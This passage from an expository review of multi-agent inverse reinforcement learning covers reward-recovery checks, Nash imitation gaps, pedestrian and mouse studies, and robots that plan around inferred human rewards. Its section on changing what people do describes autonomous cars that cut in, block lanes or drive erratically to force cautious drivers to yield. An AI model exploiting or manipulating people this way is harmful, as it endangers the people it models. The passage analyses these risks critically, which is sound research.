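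In a simulation, researchers can calculate the correlation between inferred and true rewards. (In a laboratory they can pay people by a known rule, as Nisan and Noti did in their auctions, but people may also care about things other than the money.)

This check can expose errors that the agents' performance hides. *MA-UITD* reports both measures for a simulated game in which one agent tries to reach a landmark while an adversary pushes it away. These are the results for the first agent, with discrete actions:

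| | Average return | Correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | −7.23 | |
| MA-UITD | −7.32 | 0.854 |
| MAMQL | −7.44 | −0.003 |
| MA-AIRL | −7.89 | 0.581 |

MAMQL's agent played almost as well as the demonstrators, but its inferred reward had no relationship to the true one.

Correlation can also be too strict a test. Suppose that opening a shop costs the pharmacist 50, and each later year earns her 8. The shaping change from earlier adds 90 to the reward for opening and subtracts 10 from the reward for each later year, which makes them 40 and −2. She makes the same choices under both sets of rewards, yet over a record that starts when she opens and ends before she closes, the correlation between them is −1.

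How closely inferred rewards appear to match the true ones also depends on the type of correlation used. In a task where two agents with continuous actions had to cover two landmarks, MA-UITD's rewards had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the true ones but a rank correlation of only 0.39. According to the paper, many moments had similar true rewards, so small errors could reverse their order.

### The Nash imitation gap

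Freihaut and Ramponi instead ask how far the learned policies $\hat{\boldsymbol{\pi}}$ are from a Nash equilibrium of the true game. Their measure, the Nash imitation gap, is

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat{\boldsymbol{\pi}}) = \max_i\,\max_{\pi_i}\;\Bigl[V_i^{(\pi_i,\,\hat{\pi}_{-i})} - V_i^{\hat{\boldsymbol{\pi}}}\Bigr],$$

where $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return under its true reward. This is the largest regret of any agent, and it is zero exactly when the learned policies form a Nash equilibrium. The value gap, a more traditional measure, is the most that any agent loses compared with what it earned under the demonstrators' policies.

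Suppose the recorded hunters always hunt stag and earn 3 each. An observer infers their rewards and trains two artificial hunters on them:

| What the artificial hunters do | Value gap | Nash imitation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 0 | 0 |
| Both hunt hare | 2 | 0 |
| One hunts stag, the other hare | 3 | 3 |

In the last row both earn nothing, and the hare hunter could earn 3 by switching to stag. When both hunt hare, neither can gain by switching alone, so the Nash imitation gap is zero even though the recorded pair always hunted stag. Both measures can also be zero when the inferred reward is wrong. For example, hunters trained on the payoffs that made stag dominant would always hunt stag, as the recorded pair did.

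Researchers can't calculate either gap for people whose true rewards they don't know. Using the inferred rewards instead doesn't solve this. For example, if the inferred reward is zero everywhere, nobody can gain by deviating, so the gap is zero for any behaviour.

### Perfect copies with large gaps

A single agent that matches the demonstrator's return has no more to gain from deviating than the demonstrator did. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* that this no longer holds with several agents. They consider a mediator, such as a navigation app, that learns from an expert which action to recommend to each agent.

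The example is a game of $H$ steps with two agents who share a reward. The expert recommends action 1 to both at the start, which leads them along a path with no reward. If the first agent takes action 2 instead, the game moves to a state that never appears in the demonstrations. There the expert would recommend action 3 to both, and the first agent would have nothing to gain by deviating. But the learned mediator has no data on this state and recommends action 1. The first agent can then take action 2 again and reach a path that gives a reward of 1 at nearly every remaining step.

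The learned mediator matches the expert in every state in the demonstrations, so its value gap is zero. But the first agent can still gain $H-2$ by ignoring the mediator, which is 8 in a game of ten steps.

The same thing can happen between competitors. Suppose a pharmacist never opens a shop in her rival's town because he would cut his prices if she did. The recordings then contain no price cuts, and a policy copied from the rival might keep prices high after she opens. Against that policy she would profit from entering every year, even though it reproduces everything in the recordings. In principle an inferred reward could do better than a copy, since the observer could use it to work out whether cutting prices would be worth it to the rival. But the recordings contain little evidence about what a price war would cost him.

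Tang and colleagues give two remedies. One is to use demonstrations that visit every state, and to give extra weight in training to the states that a deviating agent would reach. The other is to ask the expert what they would recommend in those states. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, similarly prove that copying demonstrators who play a Nash equilibrium leaves no gap if the copy is exact and the demonstrations cover every state. When coverage is incomplete, they can still bound the gap if each demonstrator's policy is best whatever the others do.

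A copy of the agents' behaviour can visit each state exactly as often as they do and still leave one agent with much to gain by deviating. Bergerault and colleagues construct a game in which this gain is at least $\frac{5}{3}/(1-\gamma)$, or about 17 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. Different actions in that game lead to the same states but earn very different rewards.

If researchers can't collect more data, a better algorithm won't help much. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues prove in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* that direct copying makes close to the best possible use of a fixed set of recordings. The limit on what can be learned depends on how well the recordings cover the situations agents would reach by deviating.

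### Tests on simulated agents

*General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2021) compares a multi-agent method with its single-agent counterpart, which treats the other agent as a moving obstacle. The multi-agent method approximates the rewards as quadratic and the motion as linear near each recorded path, so it can solve the approximate game exactly. The method is meant for predicting how people and robots interact, but all the tests used pairs of simulated agents with known rewards.

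In one test, the agents approached a crossing point from different roads. The researchers fixed every weight at its true value except each agent's weight on avoiding the other, which the methods had to infer. Its true magnitude was 8 for each agent. The multi-agent method inferred 7.1 and 7.3, and the single-agent method inferred 6.1 and 6.3. Both predicted held-out actions almost as well as the true rewards did. Treating the other agent as an obstacle works reasonably well when an agent only has to avoid it.

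It fails when one agent tries to influence the other. In a second test, a follower wanted to be near a leader, and the leader wanted the follower to end up at a certain place. The leader therefore went there itself, so that the follower would come too. The researchers ran this with two forms of reward for the follower's wish to be close, one quadratic and one bell-shaped:

| | Follower's weight on being near the leader | Leader's weight on where the follower is | Held-out log-likelihood |
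|---|---|---|---|
| **Quadratic:** true rewards | 10 | 25 | −3.15 |
| Multi-agent method | 9.8 | 23.9 | −3.15 |
| Single-agent method | 2.5 | 0 | −3.65 |
| **Bell-shaped:** true rewards | 10 | 25 | −3.36 |
| Multi-agent method | 8.0 | 34.3 | −3.37 |
| Single-agent method | 3.7 | 0 | −3.68 |

The single-agent method couldn't infer the leader's motive, because it assumes that nothing the leader does affects the follower. Held-out prediction clearly revealed this error, but it barely revealed the multi-agent method's error with the bell-shaped reward. In that case the leader's weight was 37% too high, yet the log-likelihood fell by only 0.01. A researcher studying real people would see the good log-likelihood and have no way of knowing that the weight was wrong.

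Aguirre Salazar and colleagues developed two methods for two-player, two-action games, one based on correlated equilibrium and the other on the logit process. They compared both with an older method that only requires the correlated-equilibrium inequalities to hold. Some of the data came from a game of chicken and the rest from SUMO, a traffic simulator, and no human drivers took part.

In the game of chicken, the data came from a correlated equilibrium. As the number of observations rose from 500 to 2,000, the average error in the correlated-equilibrium method's weights fell from 0.133 to 0.084, while the older method's error fell only from 0.133 to 0.126. The logit method's error jumped from 0.155 to 0.433 at 1,000 observations, then fell to 0.131. Its estimates of the players' precision jumped at the same point, which suggests that the method was not separating precision from payoffs.

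With payoffs based on simulated traffic, the correlated-equilibrium method's error was 0.017, compared with 0.111 for the older method. But one of each driver's eight feature weights made up at least 90% of the total, and putting all the weight on that feature would have given an error of 0.020.

The researchers then added a signal that gave each simulated driver an instruction. The correlated-equilibrium method predicted 86.4% of decisions correctly, and the older method predicted 41.8%. The test favours the correlated-equilibrium method because the signal's instructions came from a correlated equilibrium.

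The last test is closer to ordinary traffic, because the simulated drivers had no signal to coordinate them. The logit method predicted 72.6% of decisions, but the paper doesn't give the accuracy of always guessing the most common decision, so it is hard to tell how good this is. Accuracy was the same whether the method fixed both drivers' precision at 1 or estimated one driver's as 3, although the second version matched the frequencies of joint actions better. The simulator's driving rules also helped produce these decisions, so there may be no true payoffs for the method to find.

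### Recordings of pedestrians

In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2025) adapted Mehr and colleagues' maximum-entropy method to infer from recordings how much each pedestrian cares about reaching a goal, keeping away from others and saving effort. They assumed that people walk at a constant velocity, which can make the calculation fail. To prevent this, they used a rule of thumb to adjust the estimated randomness of people's choices, which sacrificed some accuracy.

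They tested the method on five older pedestrian recordings and on Speedway, a new dataset from a laser scanner at a busy campus junction. The baselines were single-agent maximum-entropy IRL and several neural networks that predict paths without inferring rewards. These are the errors in metres for the multi-agent method, the single-agent one and the two strongest networks that the researchers ran on Speedway:

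| | Speedway, average error | Speedway, final error | Older recordings, average error | Older recordings, final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent IRL | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Expert-Goals | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Single-agent IRL | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 1.17 |

The multi-agent method did best on Speedway and about as well as the networks elsewhere. On Speedway, its average error was 35% lower than that of single-agent IRL, according to Chandra and colleagues' figures, although they describe the improvement as more than twofold. The improvement was more than twofold on the older recordings.

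Speedway also contains much less data than its 500 three-person interactions suggest. The researchers built them from only 20 recorded paths, five from each direction, by combining paths from three different directions in every possible way. Many of the interactions therefore probably consist of people who were never there together and couldn't have reacted to each other. Each path also appears in 75 combinations, so if the researchers divided the combinations at random into 60% for training and 40% for testing, nearly every test path was also a training path.

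The older recordings don't have this problem, but the comparison with single-agent IRL still doesn't show why the multi-agent method does better. The single-agent method gives all pedestrians the same reward, while the multi-agent method gives each pedestrian their own weights and also models how they respond to one another as a game. Some people walk faster or keep more distance than others, and individual weights could capture this without a game model. Testing a single-agent method with separate weights for each person would show how much of the improvement comes from the game model.

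### Foraging mice

*MA-UITD* applies its offline method to five pairs of mice. The mice in each pair got a reward only if they both went to the same zone, and over time one became the leader and the other the follower. The leader's inferred reward depended mainly on its own position. The follower's rose steeply near its partner, much more than the leader's did (P = 0.026 in a paired test at one short distance). The paper concludes that leaders are motivated by location and followers by staying close to the leader.

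The researchers let the reward depend only on each mouse's position and the distance between the two, because an animal's reward could depend on almost anything, which would leave too many possibilities for the data to narrow down. The reason is sensible, but the restriction means the method has to express any motive for following as a reward for a place or for closeness.

A follower might stay close because it likes company, or because it cares only about the food and uses the leader to find out which zone to visit. Separating these motives requires knowing what the follower expects, but the method's inputs include the two mice's positions and not their headings or where they had just been. If the follower uses the leader's heading to predict where the leader will go, the method may wrongly infer that the follower likes being close.

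The restriction may also make some of the value of food show up as a reward for closeness. The mice get food when both are in the same zone, but the method adds up separate rewards for each mouse's position and the distance between them. No sum of separate position rewards can express "both in the same zone". This applies to leaders too, so it doesn't by itself explain the difference between the roles.

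The difference between the two roles is not very surprising, since a mouse counts as a follower because it goes where its partner goes. The finding also rests on only five pairs of mice. Even if all five pairs differed in the same direction, a test that ignored the size of the differences would give P = 0.0625. The finding usefully describes how the two roles differ, but it is weak evidence that followers value closeness for its own sake.

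### Predicting after a change

A researcher can test whether an inferred reward explains behaviour by keeping it fixed, changing the partner or the surroundings, and predicting what an agent with that reward would do. If the prediction is right where a copied policy fails, the reward captures more than past habits. In Fu and colleagues' simulated auctions, for example, the inferred value still led to good bids against weaker rivals, while copied bids did much worse.

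The researchers could do this with the mice by feeding the follower in a fixed zone, regardless of where the leader goes. A follower that values closeness should give up some food to stay near the leader, while one that was using the leader to find food should soon stop following. For pedestrians, they could fit the weights to data from one crowd and predict how the same people walk through a sparser one. Neither paper reports a test of this kind.

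In experiments with people, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk found that knowing how someone weighs another person's payoff helps to predict their choices in other games. But they set the money payoffs themselves, so they had far less to infer than an observer at a junction would.

Even this check can't prove that a reward is right. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that very different rewards, each paired with a different model of how agents choose, can match behaviour in every possible situation. A reward that passes the check explains the behaviour only if the assumed model of choice is roughly correct.

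The other checks support weaker claims. A high correlation in simulation is evidence that a method can recover rewards when its assumptions hold, but not that it has recovered any particular person's. A small Nash imitation gap is evidence that the learned policies are stable, but measuring it also requires the true rewards. Held-out accuracy, log-likelihood and path errors can be measured for real people, but under unchanged conditions they are evidence only that the method predicts behaviour. That may be enough for a camera that forecasts where pedestrians on the same campus will walk, but not for a robot that moves among them, because they will respond to the robot.

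## Acting on inferred rewards without harming people

A robot that moves among people changes what they do, so it has to predict how they would respond to each of its possible plans. It can start with a belief, which is a probability distribution over each person's possible reward functions, and predict how people with those reward functions would react to each plan. It then chooses a plan, carries out the first step, observes what people do, updates its belief and repeats the process. The robot can harm people if its belief is wrong or too confident, or if its plan gives their interests too little weight.

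### A 20% chance

Suppose a self-driving car meets another driver at a point where only one can pass. The car's payoffs are the same as in the earlier two-driver example (−10 for a collision, 2 for going first, 0 for yielding). The driver's approach suggests he will probably yield. But a driver in too much of a hurry to yield to anyone could approach the same way, and the car gives this explanation a 20% probability.

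If the car plans only for the more likely explanation, it expects to earn 2 by going. If it plans for both, going is worth

$$0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times (-10) = -0.4,$$

so it should yield. The threshold is 1/6, as before, so the best plan changes long before hurry becomes the more likely explanation.

The car could also slow down and watch. Suppose an ordinary driver would brake in the next second 90% of the time, and a hurried one 30% of the time. If the driver brakes, the probability that he is in a hurry falls to about 8%, and going is worth about 1.1. If he doesn't, it rises to 64%, and the car should yield. He brakes 78% of the time overall, so watching first is worth 0.84, minus a penalty for the delay. If the penalty is 0.5, this plan is worth 0.34, which is better than going or yielding immediately.

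### Keeping more than one explanation

Many methods for inverse dynamic games return only the set of weights or goals that makes the recorded paths most likely. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, instead infer a probability distribution over the possibilities. In their main example, an oncoming driver may go straight or turn left across the robot's path. Before he reaches the junction, both goals explain his movements about equally well, so a maximum-likelihood search can return either one. In one simulation, the search returned the goal of going straight, so the robot committed to crossing and could not avoid a collision when the driver turned left.

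The new method trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress data into a few random numbers and then reconstruct it. This one has a game solver inside:

1. An encoder takes the driver's last 15 positions and headings and returns a normal distribution over 16 hidden numbers, $z$.
2. A decoder turns a random draw of $z$ into a guess at the driver's goal.
3. The game solver computes the equilibrium paths for that goal.
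4. Training compares these paths with the recorded ones and adjusts both networks.

If $y$ is the recording and $q$ is the encoder's distribution, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid y)}\bigl[\log p(y\mid z)\bigr] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid y)\,\big\|\,p(z)\bigr).$$

The first term rewards guesses whose equilibrium paths match the recording. The second keeps $q$ close to a fixed normal distribution, $p(z)$, unless departing from it helps match the recording. Ambiguous movements therefore produce a wide range of possible goals. The decoder can also turn the single peak in $z$ into two peaks, one for each goal, which a filter like the one in *LUCIDGames* can't represent.

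Training adjusts the networks by differentiating the equilibrium conditions, as in the example of the two cyclists. The recordings don't need labels for the drivers' true goals. After training, the networks infer goals without the solver and can draw 1,000 possible goals in about 7 milliseconds.

Jain and colleagues trained the networks on 560 simulated encounters, then compared several planners in 1,500 simulated trials. These are the collision rates when the driver turned left:

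| How the robot chose a goal to plan for | Driver arrived first | Robot arrived first |
|---|---|---|
| Whole inferred distribution | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Most probable goal in that distribution | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood, random starting guess | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood, starting guess from the learned prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| Random draw from the learned prior, ignoring his movements | 17.83% | 7.59% |

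Maximum likelihood was hardly better than ignoring the driver's movements. Most of the improvement came from inferring a good distribution over the driver's goals, since planning for only the most probable goal still avoided nearly all the collisions. The percentages in the first column fit 129 trials per method, which would mean 0, 1, 22, 21 and 23 collisions. Zero collisions in 129 trials is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%. A "collision" means the cars came closer than they ever did when the robot knew the driver's goal, so they didn't necessarily touch.

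The extra safety did not make the robot less efficient when the driver turned left. When the driver arrived first, both planners that used the inferred distribution had lower costs than the others. When the robot arrived first, planning for only the most probable goal sometimes led both cars to enter the junction and then brake, so planning for the whole distribution was safer and more efficient. Planning for the whole distribution was slightly too cautious when the driver went straight.

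A second version of the method also uses a photograph of the other vehicle, which helps before the robot has seen it move. In one test, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight, as a substitute for turn signals. When the driver turned left and arrived first, the collision rate was 0% with photographs and 1.57% without them. In another test, trucks could not turn left, and the collision rate with left-turning cars was 0.58% with photographs and 1.73% without them. These rates would fit 0 and 2 collisions in 127 trials in the first test, and 1 and 3 collisions in 173 trials in the second, which are too few to establish that photographs make the robot safer. The photographs did reduce unnecessary steering.

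Using photographs also carries a risk. No truck in the training data ever turned left, so the networks will assign a low probability to the next one doing so, and the robot could be unprepared if it does. More generally, a probability distribution over people's goals protects them only if it includes their actual goals and is paired with a reasonable model of how they choose. The simulated drivers in these tests all played the kind of game that the method assumes, and their goals came from the same distribution as those in the training data.

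In *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games*, Sun and Murphey (2025) have a robot move among four other agents. Their method first learns how each agent would move on its own, then learns a shared cost for interactions between agents. The robot follows an equilibrium in which every agent balances the two. After training on 50 simulated recordings, it kept further from the others than a policy that ignored them, and was no less efficient. However, the other agents planned as if the robot were one of them, which real pedestrians may not do.

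### Planning for what will soon be clear

A robot that plans for several goals a person might have can be too cautious if it assumes it will never learn which one is right. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian in the road who may keep walking or turn back. If the car needs one path that is safe in both cases, both sides of the road are blocked and it has to brake hard. But the pedestrian's next few steps will probably show which way they are going.

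A contingency game assumes that the car will know the person's goal by a certain moment, called the branching time $t_b$. The car plans a separate path for each goal $\theta$, but all the paths must start with the same actions:

$$\min \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, J_R\bigl(\mathbf{z}^{R}_{\theta}, \mathbf{z}^{H}_{\theta}\bigr) \quad\text{subject to}\quad u^{R}_{\theta,t} = u^{R}_{\theta',t}\ \text{ for all } \theta, \theta' \text{ and } t < t_b.$$

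Here $b(\theta)$ is the probability that the person's goal is $\theta$, and $J_R$ is the car's cost. If the goal is $\theta$, the car and the person follow the paths $\mathbf{z}^{R}_{\theta}$ and $\mathbf{z}^{H}_{\theta}$, and $u^{R}_{\theta,t}$ is the car's action at step $t$. For each goal, the person responds optimally to the path the car would take for that goal. The solution is therefore an equilibrium between one car and several possible pedestrians.

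If the branching time is the first step, the paths have nothing in common and the car has to choose one without knowing which is right. If it is the last step, the car plans as though it will never learn more. With a branching time in between, the car can move forward slowly while keeping both options open.

To estimate the branching time, the planner simulates the person heading for each goal in turn, calculates when it would assign that goal a probability of about 96%, and uses the latest of these times. The car carries out only the first planned action, then updates its belief by Bayes' rule using the person's latest position and plans again.

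Peters and colleagues tested this on simulated encounters with a pedestrian and on motorway overtaking, with 70 starting positions in each. Planners that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often than the others, all of which failed less than 1% of the time. The contingency planner also had lower costs than one that assumed it would never learn more. This advantage depended on estimating the branching time, as a version that always expected its uncertainty to be resolved at the next step did worse.

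Assuming that waiting will remove all uncertainty can make it look too attractive. In the two-driver example, a car that expected to resolve its uncertainty by watching for one second would value watching at 1.6 before subtracting the penalty for the delay, when the true value is 0.84. If the penalty were 1, the car would choose to watch, although it would do better to yield immediately.

The planner also needs a list of possible goals, and a pedestrian who stops to pick something up may not fit any of them. The number of combinations of goals grows exponentially with the number of people, so three people with two possible goals each give eight combinations.

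### Changing what people do

A machine that can predict how people will respond to its actions can choose actions that produce a particular response. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) used IRL to learn a reward function for human drivers. A car then planned its actions by assuming that the person would respond optimally under that reward function. Although the researchers had not programmed these behaviours, the car merged in front of people to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction so that they would go first.

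The user study suggests that the car could change real people's driving in the intended ways, but it is not evidence that people welcome this influence or are better off for it. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later account of the work, describes it as a leader-follower game in which the car acts and the person responds. It reports that the car's behaviour was more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer.

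In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car also probes drivers to learn about them, for example by inching forward to find out how attentive a driver is. Probing worked significantly better than passive observation. But an inattentive driver may fail to react safely to the probe.

The car uses the same model of a person whether it backs up to let them through or cuts in front of them for its own benefit. Our original driver yields if she thinks the chance that the other car will go is more than one in six. A car designed to consider her interests could use this to make it clear that she can go. A car designed to pursue only its own goal could exploit her by always going, because she will yield to avoid a crash. It could also manipulate her by driving erratically, so that she wrongly believes it won't stop.

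Suppose another driver is more afraid of collisions and values one at −40 instead of −10. She will yield if she thinks the chance that the other car will go is greater than 1 in 21. The people who most want to avoid a crash are therefore the easiest to force to yield, and a car that infers their rewards more accurately can exploit them more reliably. This tactic may not work for long, since a driver who is repeatedly cut off may learn to speed up instead. If the car still predicts that she will slow down, it could then cause a collision.

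### Counting the effect on other people

A designer can make a machine less selfish by adding other people's interests to its reward. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, do this for a machine that uses a place before other people do, such as a robot in a shared kitchen. If it finishes its task in state $s'$, it receives an extra

$$\gamma\lambda \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s').$$

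Each $V$ is a possible account of how well later users could do from each state, $P(V)$ is its probability, and $\lambda$ is the machine's altruism weight.

In one simulated kitchen, cooking with peanuts contaminated the room, and the next cook was allergic to them. A selfish planner left the mess. A planner that imagined itself as the next cook took one step to clean up, but the next cook still could not use the kitchen. The considerate planner took two steps to disinfect it, and the next cook could work normally. A machine that assumes everyone else has the same needs it does can therefore cause harm even when it tries to avoid it.

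An earlier version, also called *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), includes a test in which two agents act at the same time. Both need the same key to make a box, and the second follows a fixed policy. The first agent's altruism weight determines how much each of them earns:

| Altruism weight of first agent | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
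| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and spares the second a loss of 90, so even a tiny weight on the second agent's reward is enough to make the first return it. With a weight above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which helps the second agent but doesn't improve their total reward. In a similar test in the 2022 paper, where the second agent arrived later, a high weight led the first to carry extra materials for it, even though this reduced the first agent's reward by more than it raised the second's.

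The designer also has to decide how to combine different people's interests. In another test, the machine could leave a doll anywhere in a room for five later users. Three versions of the machine had the same information about what people wanted but used it differently. When it maximised the users' average outcome, it left the doll near most of them. When it maximised the worst outcome, it left the doll in the best place for the user who was furthest away. When it was penalised for making people worse off but not rewarded for making them better off, it left the doll where it was.

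Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that a designer could also set the weight to make the machine harm people. The machine may avoid finishing its task if the extra term is negative. They prove that this won't happen if there is no discounting, every step gives the machine a negative reward and some policy always finishes. They also note that different people's rewards may be on different scales, which makes the weights hard to choose.

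In most of these experiments, the machine had exact values for how well later users could do from each state. When rewards are inferred, potential shaping can make these estimates badly wrong. Suppose an open shop is worth 80 more to our pharmacist than no shop. The shaping change from earlier lowers her expected return from an open shop by 100, so a machine that infers the shaped reward will estimate that an open shop is worth 20 less to her than none. It will still predict all her choices correctly, but it would choose not to give her a shop if it could. A larger altruism weight would only make it give more weight to this wrong estimate. In the simulated kitchen described earlier, a more altruistic AI likewise failed to help its partner.

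### Serving a reward the machine is unsure of

A considerate planner still has its own reward, whereas in an assistance game the machine and the person share one reward, which only the person knows. The machine tries to maximise this reward while learning what it is from the person's behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) introduced this model.

Uncertainty about what a person wants can give a machine a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose a kitchen robot thinks there is a 60% chance that Ana wants a soup delivered now, which would be worth 1 to her, and a 40% chance that she is saving it for a guest, in which case delivering it would be worth $-2$ to her. Delivering the soup without asking has an expected value of $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$. If being asked is worth $-0.1$ to her and she answers truthfully, asking first and delivering only if she wants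 the soup now has an expected value of $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$.

The robot will stop asking once it is more than 95% sure that Ana wants the soup now. If its model of how she chooses is wrong, it could become that sure and still be mistaken. An assistance game also doesn't settle what the robot should do if Ana wants the soup delivered and Ben wants to keep it. Someone has to decide how to combine their interests into the shared reward.

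### Learning during the interaction

In many interactions, the machine and the person want different things. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, have a learner infer another agent's reward while it pursues its own. They call the other agent the expert. The learner repeats two steps:

1. It interacts with the expert and adjusts the expert's inferred reward to make the expert's actions more likely.
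2. It adjusts its own behaviour to earn more, taking into account how this would change what it infers about the expert.

The second step usually requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. The method estimates them by making small random changes to the parameters and measuring the effect. For an interaction of $H$ steps, this reduces the computation from the order of $H^2$ to the order of $H$.

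In one simulation, a robot and a human had to navigate around each other. These were their total rewards under policies computed from each method's inferred rewards:

| | Robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards known | −20.22 | −12.98 |
| Interactive method | −21.09 | −13.16 |
| Method that assumes a shared reward | −54.20 | −38.09 |
| Method that learns from recordings made with the robot's initial reward | −101.45 | −41.40 |

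The interactive method did almost as well as if both rewards had been known. The method that assumed a shared reward did well in a fully cooperative game, but otherwise did much worse for both agents. An observer who wrongly assumes that two agents want the same thing may therefore misunderstand them both. This result doesn't count against building a robot to serve a person.

A high score can also be misleading. In another simulation, two agents tried to keep an adversary away from a landmark. With the true rewards they scored 5.03, which Mao and colleagues treat as the best achievable result, but they scored 13.09 with the method that learned from recordings. The adversary's policy also came from inferred rewards, so the agents were probably playing against a poor imitation of the adversary. A robot that does well against its model of a person may do much worse against the real person.

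In that simulation, both sides acted randomly at first, which would be unacceptable on a road. The method also improves only the learner's own reward. Mao and colleagues suggest using it to defend computer systems by inferring what an attacker wants, but an attacker could also use it to learn about a defender.

### Putting a limit on risk

A designer may want to rule out some outcomes entirely instead of weighing them against the machine's other goals. *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhao, 2022) takes a single-agent method for doing this and extends it to several agents. Apprenticeship learning infers a reward from demonstrations and trains a policy on it. The safety-aware version then calculates whether the policy meets a requirement, such as a probability below 5% of reaching an unsafe area within 10 steps. If it doesn't, the method learns again, using the paths that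 lead to the unsafe area as counterexamples.

This catches risks that are small at each step but add up. A policy with a 1% chance of entering the unsafe area at every step has a 9.6% chance of entering it within 10 steps, so it would fail the check. To pass, it would need to keep the risk to about 0.5% per step.

The designer has to list the unsafe states and choose the limit, since demonstrations don't determine how much risk other people should have to accept. The calculation also depends on a model of how everyone else will behave. If the model predicts that a driver will always yield, a policy of driving straight at him can pass the check.
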